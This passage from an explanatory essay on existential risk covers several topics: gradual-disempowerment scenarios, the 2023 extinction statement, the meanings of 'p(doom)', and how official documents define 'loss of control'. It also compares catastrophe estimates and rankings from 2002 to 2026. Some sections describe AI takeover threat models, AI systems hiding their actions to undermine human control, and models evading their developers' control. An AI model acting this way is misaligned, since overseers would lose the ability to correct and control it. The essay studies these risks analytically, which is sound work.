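- spending on the AI sector: 10 × 1.2³⁰ ≈ 2,374.

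People are about a third richer, but they are disempowered in relative terms because their share of the economy has fallen from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. The disempowerment becomes absolute if the AI sector bids up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford food and heating.

In culture, ideas have needed human followers, which has limited the harm they can do, because an ideology that destroys its believers usually dies with them. If AI systems write, share and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without being good for anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an unstable personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and a few lines of instruction can now make other companies' models imitate it.

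Rulers have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same, and it could also use AI for policing and war. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives even a dictator some reason to show restraint.

These systems may not correct one another. If machines take the jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output and of major business decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, since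 a country that adopts them on its own may fall behind, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

### Addition or revival?

Bostrom's "whimper" is an obvious precursor of these scenarios. In it, competition among uploads and machine minds gradually removes what we value. Bostrom also distinguished types that lose only their share of resources from types that die out, which is close to the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment.

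| Slow scenario | What wears away | How it ends | Earlier slow scenarios it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Activities we value but that do not help their owners compete | Gradually | Robin Hanson's race to colonise space |
| Christiano, 2019 | People's ability to understand and steer society | Gradually, or in a chain of failures | None by name, but he says none of his concerns is new |
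| Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Society's ability to recover from shocks | A trigger causes collapse | Neither Bostrom's whimper nor Christiano's essay |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Society's need for people | Gradually, perhaps in extinction | Bostrom's whimper, Christiano and Kasirzadeh |

Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's description of the whimper, so they were openly developing an old idea. Kasirzadeh cites the same Bostrom paper, but only for its warning about superintelligence. Her references omit *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which argued in 2018 that a fragile society might collapse after an ordinary shock, although she thanks one of its authors, Matthijs Maas, for comments. She does cite Jay Forrester, whose computer model of the world was the forerunner of the one in *The Limits to Growth*. She therefore openly revives a method from the 1970s in her systems analysis, but largely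 doesn't acknowledge its parallels with more recent work.

Bostrom never dropped the slow scenario, so "revival" is too strong a word for it as a whole. He developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where uploaded minds hand over one mental function after another to more efficient programs until nobody conscious is left. In *Superintelligence* he called a similar outcome a "Disneyland with no children". The idea had few followers until companies began to sell capable AI systems that anyone could use.

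Gradual disempowerment also remains distinct from the whimper. In Butler's future, people live comfortably as pets but have no power, whereas in a whimper our descendants might keep their power and lose everything that made it worth having. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss of power an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, though someone who cares only about well-being could disagree.

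The remedies differ too. Bostrom thought only a singleton, such as a world government, might be able to stop the competition. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning implies that this would leave everyone relying on one state that might no longer need them.

### Objections to the slow scenarios

Toby Ord's use of "catastrophe" in *The Precipice* seems to exclude accumulative risk by definition. Kasirzadeh quotes him as reserving the word for "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. A threshold for lost value creates a similar difficulty. Suppose that an event is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys at least 90 per cent of the future's expected value, and that eleven changes in a row each destroy a fifth of what is left. Then

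0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09,

so 91 per cent of the value has gone, although none of the eleven events was an existential catastrophe. This is a weakness in definitions that look for one event, and it gives no reason to think the loss less serious. Bostrom's 2002 definition avoids it by asking only about the outcome.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread than that their effects last. Another objection is that nobody could predict so many interacting problems. She answers that the complexity is real and that regulators should monitor it. That is a good reason for research, but it doesn't show how likely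 her scenario is.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. treat technology as the force that drives history and people as passive. Their feedback loops all make matters worse. He argues that people who lose jobs and influence organise, strike, vote and sometimes revolt, so a smooth slide without serious opposition is unlikely. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe a rumour that their bank is failing will withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of advanced AI might likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

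Jedlička is right that both papers say little about organised opposition, but he overstates how passive the people in them are. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that whoever stops first would lose out to competitors, and that AI companies will use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion. The two sides therefore disagree about whether opposition would be strong enough, which neither has measured. Jedlička's argument is also only partly reassuring, since the conflicts he expects could themselves be dangerous.

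AI systems that do what their owners ask could warn people about disempowerment and help them avoid it. This would help people who did not understand the danger, but it would not remove the incentives to automate. Two companies might each prefer that neither replaced its staff, but each would go bankrupt if only the other did so. Honest advice to both would be to automate, unless they could make and enforce an agreement not to.

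Owning shares in AI companies might protect people whose labour has lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that owners can also lose their position when an economy grows quickly, as England's landed aristocracy did during the industrial revolution.

### The statement on extinction and the charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

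The statement did not use the word "existential" or mention lost potential. It returned to the older, narrower fear of extinction, which does not depend on a theory about humanity's future. It also gave no mechanism, so people who expected a sudden takeover and people who worried about engineered viruses could both sign it.

Critics replied that such talk distracts from harm that AI already does. *Nature* made this argument in an editorial that June. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and three colleagues had made a similar argument in March, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They wanted attention to go to the exploitation of workers, the copying of people's work and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially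 serious".

Kasirzadeh wrote partly to end this quarrel. If surveillance, manipulation and unemployment can add up to an existential catastrophe, work on present harms is also work on existential risk. The argument gives the two camps a reason to cooperate, but only on harms that weaken society as a whole. A biased hiring program is unjust even if it brings civilisation no closer to collapse, and Gebru's side may not want the importance of that injustice to depend on its contribution to existential risk.

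In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can only attend to one kind of danger. It does not settle whether legislators, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money, neglect one for the other.

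### The many meanings of "p(doom)"

Members of online forums about AI used "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom, half-jokingly for years before newspapers picked it up in 2023. People disagree about what counts as doom, so the term is less precise than it looks.

Christiano's use of the word shows the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from 2019, he spoke of "10% doominess" and then explained that he meant the future would be 10 per cent worse in expectation because of a failure to align AI. That could describe a 10 per cent chance of losing everything or a certainty of losing a tenth. In 2023 he published separate figures for separate outcomes:

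- AI takes over: 22 per cent
- most humans die within ten years of the development of powerful AI: 20 per cent
- humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years: 46 per cent

Any of these figures could be called his p(doom), and the largest is more than twice the smallest, mainly because people can ruin their future without dying or losing a war against machines.

Slow scenarios make the term "doom" even less clear. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI after developing it and die out as a result. Someone who used "doom" only for a sudden takeover would not count that 50 per cent.

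### "Loss of control" in official documents

Governments have mostly preferred terms other than "existential risk". In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of unintended "issues of control", but did not mention existential risk or extinction.

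The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs. Its first full edition, in January 2025, describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, some experts think outcomes as severe as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" are credible.

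The same edition distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems work to undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do. Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising it because they trust the systems too much or because decisions have become too fast and complex to oversee. Official language thus covers both a takeover and a gradual loss of control. The second edition, in February 2026, keeps loss of control as a category and treats risks to human autonomy separately.

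Researchers can lose distinctions when they adopt this broad term. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has one category for "gradual or accumulative loss of control". It describes the category in Kasirzadeh's terms, as disruptions that build up until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. But its worked example is gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to live. This can happen without a critical event, so a regulator who waited for one might act too late.

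Laws use "loss of control" and "catastrophic" even more narrowly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. One of the causes it lists is a model that evades its developer's control. The threshold of 50 people is far below the 800 million deaths that some researchers require for a global catastrophe. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the law's definition excludes gradual disempowerment, however severe.

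These documents use the term "loss of control" for practical reasons. An inspector can check whether a company can shut down its model, but not whether humanity still has most of its potential. The term also lets governments avoid arguing about what humanity should do with its future.

Campaigners have warned of slower dangers from AI as well as extinction. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause and asked whether people should automate away all jobs and risk losing control of civilisation. The 22-word statement published later that year left the slower dangers out. In October 2025 the institute published a statement that lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and loss of freedom along with human extinction. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and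 strong public support for building it.

### Does "existential risk" now mean AI?

Much of the public has accepted that AI could endanger humanity, whatever they call the danger. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure combines mild worry with serious fear. The question itself mentioned a threat to survival, so we can't tell how many people would have raised the subject unprompted. We also can't tell whether they imagined a sudden takeover, a war or a slow decline.

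In practice, people who work on AI have come to use "existential risk" more narrowly. They often say "x-risk" and expect others to understand that they mean AI. "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", the version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, does not mention AI in its title.

In more careful writing, "existential risk" has kept its general meaning. Kasirzadeh and Jedlička both put "AI" in front of the phrase, which would be unnecessary if it already meant risk from AI. Kasirzadeh also names supervolcanoes and nuclear war as sources of existential catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still uses the term for all the main dangers behind the Doomsday Clock.

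## Lists of dangers and estimates compared, 2002 to 2026

In 2002, Bostrom ranked eleven "bangs" roughly by how likely he thought each was to wipe out intelligent life that originated on earth. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and somebody switching off a computer simulation that we live in third. AI came only fourth, followed by a genetically engineered disease, a nanotechnology accident, something unforeseen, a physics experiment that goes wrong, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and gave no numerical estimates.

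Bostrom did give one overall estimate, writing that setting the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reports that the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Hour* a year later, gave our civilisation a 50 per cent chance of surviving to 2100. Rees's figure sounds gloomier, but it includes disasters that Bostrom would have called endurable, because people might rebuild a civilisation that fell.

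*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported guesses about eight dangers from participants at a conference in Oxford that July. Toby Ord gave his own estimates for a longer list in *The Precipice* (2020). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had about 170 participants. Roughly half were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, first forecasting alone and then debating in groups.

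Most of the more recent lists give no probabilities. The Global Challenges Foundation published *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* in December 2025. The report, which World Academy summarises, covers five dangers, starting with climate change. The largest recent survey with numerical estimates asked 2,778 AI researchers only about AI.

| List | Who gave the estimates | Outcome | Time span | Overall chance |
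|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | One philosopher | Existential disaster | None given | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | One astronomer | Our civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Participants | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 1 in 6 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts | Human extinction | To 2100 | 6% (median) |
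| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% (median) |
| AI researchers, published 2024 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | Extinction or something equally bad, from AI only | Varied with the question | 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2025 | The foundation | Global catastrophe | None given | None given |

Several of the overall figures are similar. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century "fairly typical" among people who had examined the question. These figures are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, because Bostrom helped write the 2008 survey and Ord worked at his institute. The superforecasters, most of whom came from outside the field, gave a much lower figure.

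### Why the figures do not line up

*The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the 2022 results, says that Ord gave a 16 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, sixteen times the superforecasters' figure. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. If we count whichever happens first,

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of extinction + chance of permanent collapse + chance of permanent dystopia.

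Nobody can work out the first term on the right from the total alone. Ord's period also runs for a hundred years, to about 2120. If the risk were the same every year, his chance for the eighty years to 2100 would be

1 − (5/6)^0.8 ≈ 14 per cent.

If, for illustration, half of all existential catastrophes were extinctions, Ord's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 7 per cent, close to the experts' 6 per cent but far above the superforecasters' 1 per cent. Some of the gap comes from the different questions they answered, and some is real disagreement.

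The word "catastrophe" causes a similar problem. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament organisers' summary, gives the experts' median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 as 20 per cent, which is higher than Ord's 1 in 6. But the tournament counted any event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe, and people might recover from most of those. For genetically engineered diseases, it also used a lower threshold of 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million deaths.

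The 2008 survey shows how much the threshold matters. Its participants put the chance of a natural pandemic killing a billion people at 5 per cent, and the chance of one killing everybody at 0.05 per cent, a hundred times lower. For AI both figures were 5 per cent. They apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. (Comparing medians like this is only a rough guide, since the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.)

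### The same dangers on each list

In the next table, the 2008 and 2022 figures are median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, while the 2020 figures are for existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Rank in 2002 | 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Foundation's list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1st | 5% | Part of "other" risks, 2% in all | Not asked | Not asked | Absent |
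| Nanotechnology accident | 6th | 0.5% | Part of the same 2% | Not asked | Not asked | Absent |
| AI | 4th | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | Only in military decisions |
| Engineered pandemics | 5th | 2% | About 3% | 1% | 0.01% | No separate entry |
| Climate change | 11th | Not asked | 0.1% | Not asked | Not asked | Listed first |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | Under weapons of mass destruction |
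| Supervolcanoes | Left out | Not asked | 0.01% | With other natural causes | With other natural causes | Absent |

The estimates in each row come from different people, so a change along a row does not show that anyone changed their mind. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

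### How nanotechnology dropped off the list

Bostrom worried about the machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, which would build things molecule by molecule. Most of what people now call nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes, never worried Bostrom. He imagined robots the size of bacteria that could feed on dirt or living matter and copy themselves until they had consumed the biosphere. He thought they would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them.

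The accidental version, known as "grey goo", lost support first. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that factories would be simpler and more efficient if their machines did not copy themselves, so manufacturers would have no reason to build machines that might escape and multiply. Better analysis lowered the estimated risk, and it came from the person most closely associated with the technology. His argument did not rule out somebody building such machines on purpose.

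The case against nanotechnology weapons was less definite. In 2015 Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who knew the subject and found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The National Academy of Sciences had earlier identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not consider them a reliable guide to what real factories could do. Two of the five, Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix, thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given plenty of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. The American government was then spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but had no focused effort on molecular manufacturing.

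The decade has passed without such factories. We can learn little from that about Drexler's forecast, since the money and the agreement never came, but it makes the danger less urgent. Open Philanthropy's interviewees also thought that anyone watching the field closely would probably see dangerous abilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. People could reasonably turn to other dangers without deciding that this one was impossible.

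*Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that by 2023 hardly anybody still talked about nanotechnology, which had been one of the most feared existential risks fifteen years earlier. A commenter replied that the technology had progressed much more slowly than the people who feared it had expected. Slow progress and a shift of attention to other dangers probably both explain the change, but they are hard to separate because slow progress gave people a reason to look elsewhere.

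Ord also folded nanotechnology into a broader category of "other" man-made risks, which includes dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments. He gave these five risks a combined 2 per cent, so at least one must be 0.4 per cent or more, four times his figure for nuclear war. He did not say which. Nanotechnology may therefore have kept a higher estimate than dangers that get far more attention. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* treats nanotechnology partly as something that could make other dangers worse, for instance by speeding up the development of AI.

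### AI: higher on the list, with no agreement on the number

The two groups in the tournament disagreed most about AI. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. The organisers had offered incentives for sharing the best arguments, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the continued disagreement.

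Events have since settled some of the short-term questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews the 38 questions with known answers, reports almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, because the questions also covered subjects such as clean energy, where the forecasters expected too much progress. A forecaster who underestimated AI's abilities may still be right that capable AI will not kill everyone.

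AI researchers' estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Extinction of the human species* reports that, in one survey, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent across different wordings. Ord's category is also imprecise. He mostly describes a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift to a future run by machines, without saying whether his 10 per cent includes them.

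In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord pointed out that language models are not inherently agents, so the takeover he had described in 2020 did not directly apply to them. He expected people to build agents out of them anyway, and companies now sell such agents widely. He also thought that competition between the largest technology companies had made the danger worse. He said whether each change raised or lowered the risk but did not give a new percentage.

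### Engineered pandemics and the border with AI

A disease could cause extinction on its own only if it reached almost everybody and killed or sterilised nearly all of them. According to *Extinction of the human species*, there is no known credible account of a natural disease doing this, but the paper describes two ways engineered diseases might at least bring down civilisation. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so fast that supplies of food, water and power fail. In the "stealth" scenario, a disease infects most of humanity before anyone has symptoms.

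Specialists disagree widely about the danger from engineered disease. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged extinction from this cause extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics also includes existential catastrophes short of extinction, but it is still hard to reconcile with their view. *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that his figures for both engineered pandemics and AI are too high. In the tournament, the experts' median estimate was a hundred times the superforecasters'.

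Ord thought Covid-19 exposed serious weaknesses in health agencies and showed that countries unite against a common threat for only a few months. But it also showed that companies could produce several vaccines within a year, when most experts had expected it to take at least two years. He added that language models might help more people make dangerous viruses.

If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the deaths could be counted under either AI or pandemics. A forecaster who counted them under both would overstate the total risk, and one who moved them from pandemics to AI would make the risk from engineered disease appear to fall when it hadn't.

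### Climate change rises on the lists as the worst case recedes

Climate change has risen on these lists while nanotechnology has fallen. It was last among the bangs in 2002, and in 2008 it appeared only because several respondents wrote it in. Now it heads the foundation's list, even though the evidence on extreme warming has become somewhat more reassuring.

Ord gives two reasons for thinking that the existential risk from warming has fallen since he wrote his book. First, the world is no longer on the highest of the four standard paths for emissions and is heading somewhere between the lowest two. Second, scientists have narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, from 1.5 to 4.5 °C down to 2.5 to 4 °C. They used to give about a one-in-six chance that the true value was above 4.5 °C, and now give only about a one-in-twenty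 chance that it is above 5 °C.

He distinguishes two reasons for the lower estimate. People's actions lowered emissions and so reduced the risk, which was a success of policy. Better knowledge of climate sensitivity lowered the estimate only by showing that the risk had been smaller all along.

Extreme warming remains possible. In one model, low clouds over the oceans break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, which adds another 8 °C of warming. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst cases were "dangerously unexplored", partly because warming could make other dangers worse. The foundation's list covers global catastrophes, so a danger can deserve first place on it without being likely to cause extinction.

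### Supervolcanoes, left out and then included

Bostrom left supervolcanoes off his 2002 list because he considered them too unlikely. He opened the 2008 conference by citing the eruption of Toba, which some scientists believed had nearly wiped out our ancestors, but the conference survey had no question about eruptions. In 2013 Bostrom again called extinction from such natural causes extremely unlikely within a century or so.

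Ord listed supervolcanoes separately, at 1 in 10,000. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that is about a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets together. It also accounts for nearly all of his estimate for natural dangers. This need not mean that he disagreed with Bostrom, since Ord listed even a danger he put at one in a billion, and he counted permanent collapse as well as extinction.

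Later lists differ on supervolcanoes. A 2024 assessment for the American government by RAND, a research organisation, covers them, while the foundation's 2025 list omits them and includes asteroids. *Extinction of the human species* reports that eruptions as large as Toba happen somewhere between once every 60,000 years and once every 6 million years. Volcanologists doubt that such an eruption could kill everybody, and newer evidence suggests that Toba did not come close to doing so.

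Ord has a general argument for low natural risk, which AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains. Humans have lived through about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of killing us in each, the chance of surviving them all would be

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 in a billion.

A 2019 study used the survival record of the whole genus *Homo* to put the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Bostrom had warned against this kind of reasoning in 2002, because only people whose ancestors survived can look back at the record, and it would look reassuring to them even if most such species died out. Baum (2022) also argues that the record makes natural risks look too small, partly because it predates the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

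### Why other dangers fell

Nuclear war ranked second in 2002, but Ord's table puts its risk at 0.1 per cent. Part of the reason is that countries have cut their arsenals from a total of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. Ord also saw no known way for a war with current arsenals to kill everyone. By 2024 he thought that nuclear risk was rising again, with a war in Europe and a likely new arms race, just as the MacArthur Foundation withdrew about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

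The dangers that lost ground did so in different ways.

| Danger | Did evidence lower it? | Did attention move on? | Did it join a broader category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey goo | Yes, factories do not need self-copying machines | Yes | Yes, Ord's "other" risks |
| Nanotechnology weapons | Partly, progress was slow | Yes | Yes, Ord's "other" risks |
| Nuclear war | Partly, and disarmament helped | Yes, in funding | No |
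| Switching off a simulation | No | Yes | No |
| Physics experiments | Yes, though most of it is older than the 2002 list | Yes | Yes, Ord's "other" risks |
| Asteroids | Yes, from sky surveys | No | No |

The possibility that we live in a simulation that could be shut down is the clearest example of a danger that left the lists only because attention shifted. Bostrom wrote that it would be dishonest to omit it until somebody refuted the argument for it. Nobody has refuted that argument to general satisfaction, yet the later lists omit the danger, perhaps because there seemed little point in ranking something that nobody can do anything about.

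The main evidence that physics experiments are safe is that cosmic rays have long produced more violent collisions than any accelerator without destroying anything. Published estimates of the chance of disaster at one American collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. This range suggests that even a well-understood danger can't be given a precise probability if it has never happened.

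### What counting publications can show

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for every document that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437 and, after removing irrelevant groups, studied 1,105. The number published each year grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A fifteenfold rise in 13 years means a doubling time of

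13 × ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 3.3 years.

*Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (2016), which used a different catalogue, found that all the science indexed there doubled about every 24 years between 1980 and 2012, while research on climate change doubled roughly every four years. At the overall rate, 10 documents would become only about 15 in 13 years. The literature on existential risk has therefore grown much faster than science in general, although fast growth is easier from 10 documents than from 10,000.

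Jehn and colleagues identified the documents' subjects by grouping those that cited the same sources. AI was the largest subject and climate change a close second. Research on food supplies after a catastrophe formed its own group from 2015. In 2020 the number of documents on pandemics rose while every other group shrank or stayed the same size, probably because researchers had turned to Covid-19. Overall growth resumed afterwards, so this shift of attention was temporary.

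Counts like these miss a good deal of research. Scientists have studied nuclear war for as long as they have studied man-made climate change, but many of them use neither search term, so nuclear war has no group of its own. The search also picked up documents that mention a term only in passing, and some that use "existential risk" to mean something else, such as a patient's illness. Because Jehn and colleagues counted both terms together, their totals cannot show whether "global catastrophic risk" has been replacing "existential risk".

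Shares can also mislead. If a subject had 5 of 10 documents in one year and 30 of 150 in another, its share would fall from a half to a fifth while its output grew sixfold. Work on governance was prominent before 2010 and has since shrunk as a share of the literature, but that alone does not mean researchers abandoned it.

Bostrom, the best-known believer in the danger of nanotechnology, ranked it first in 2002 and in 2013 still named it beside biotechnology and AI as a source of significant existential risk. His papers are better evidence of concern about nanotechnology than any count.
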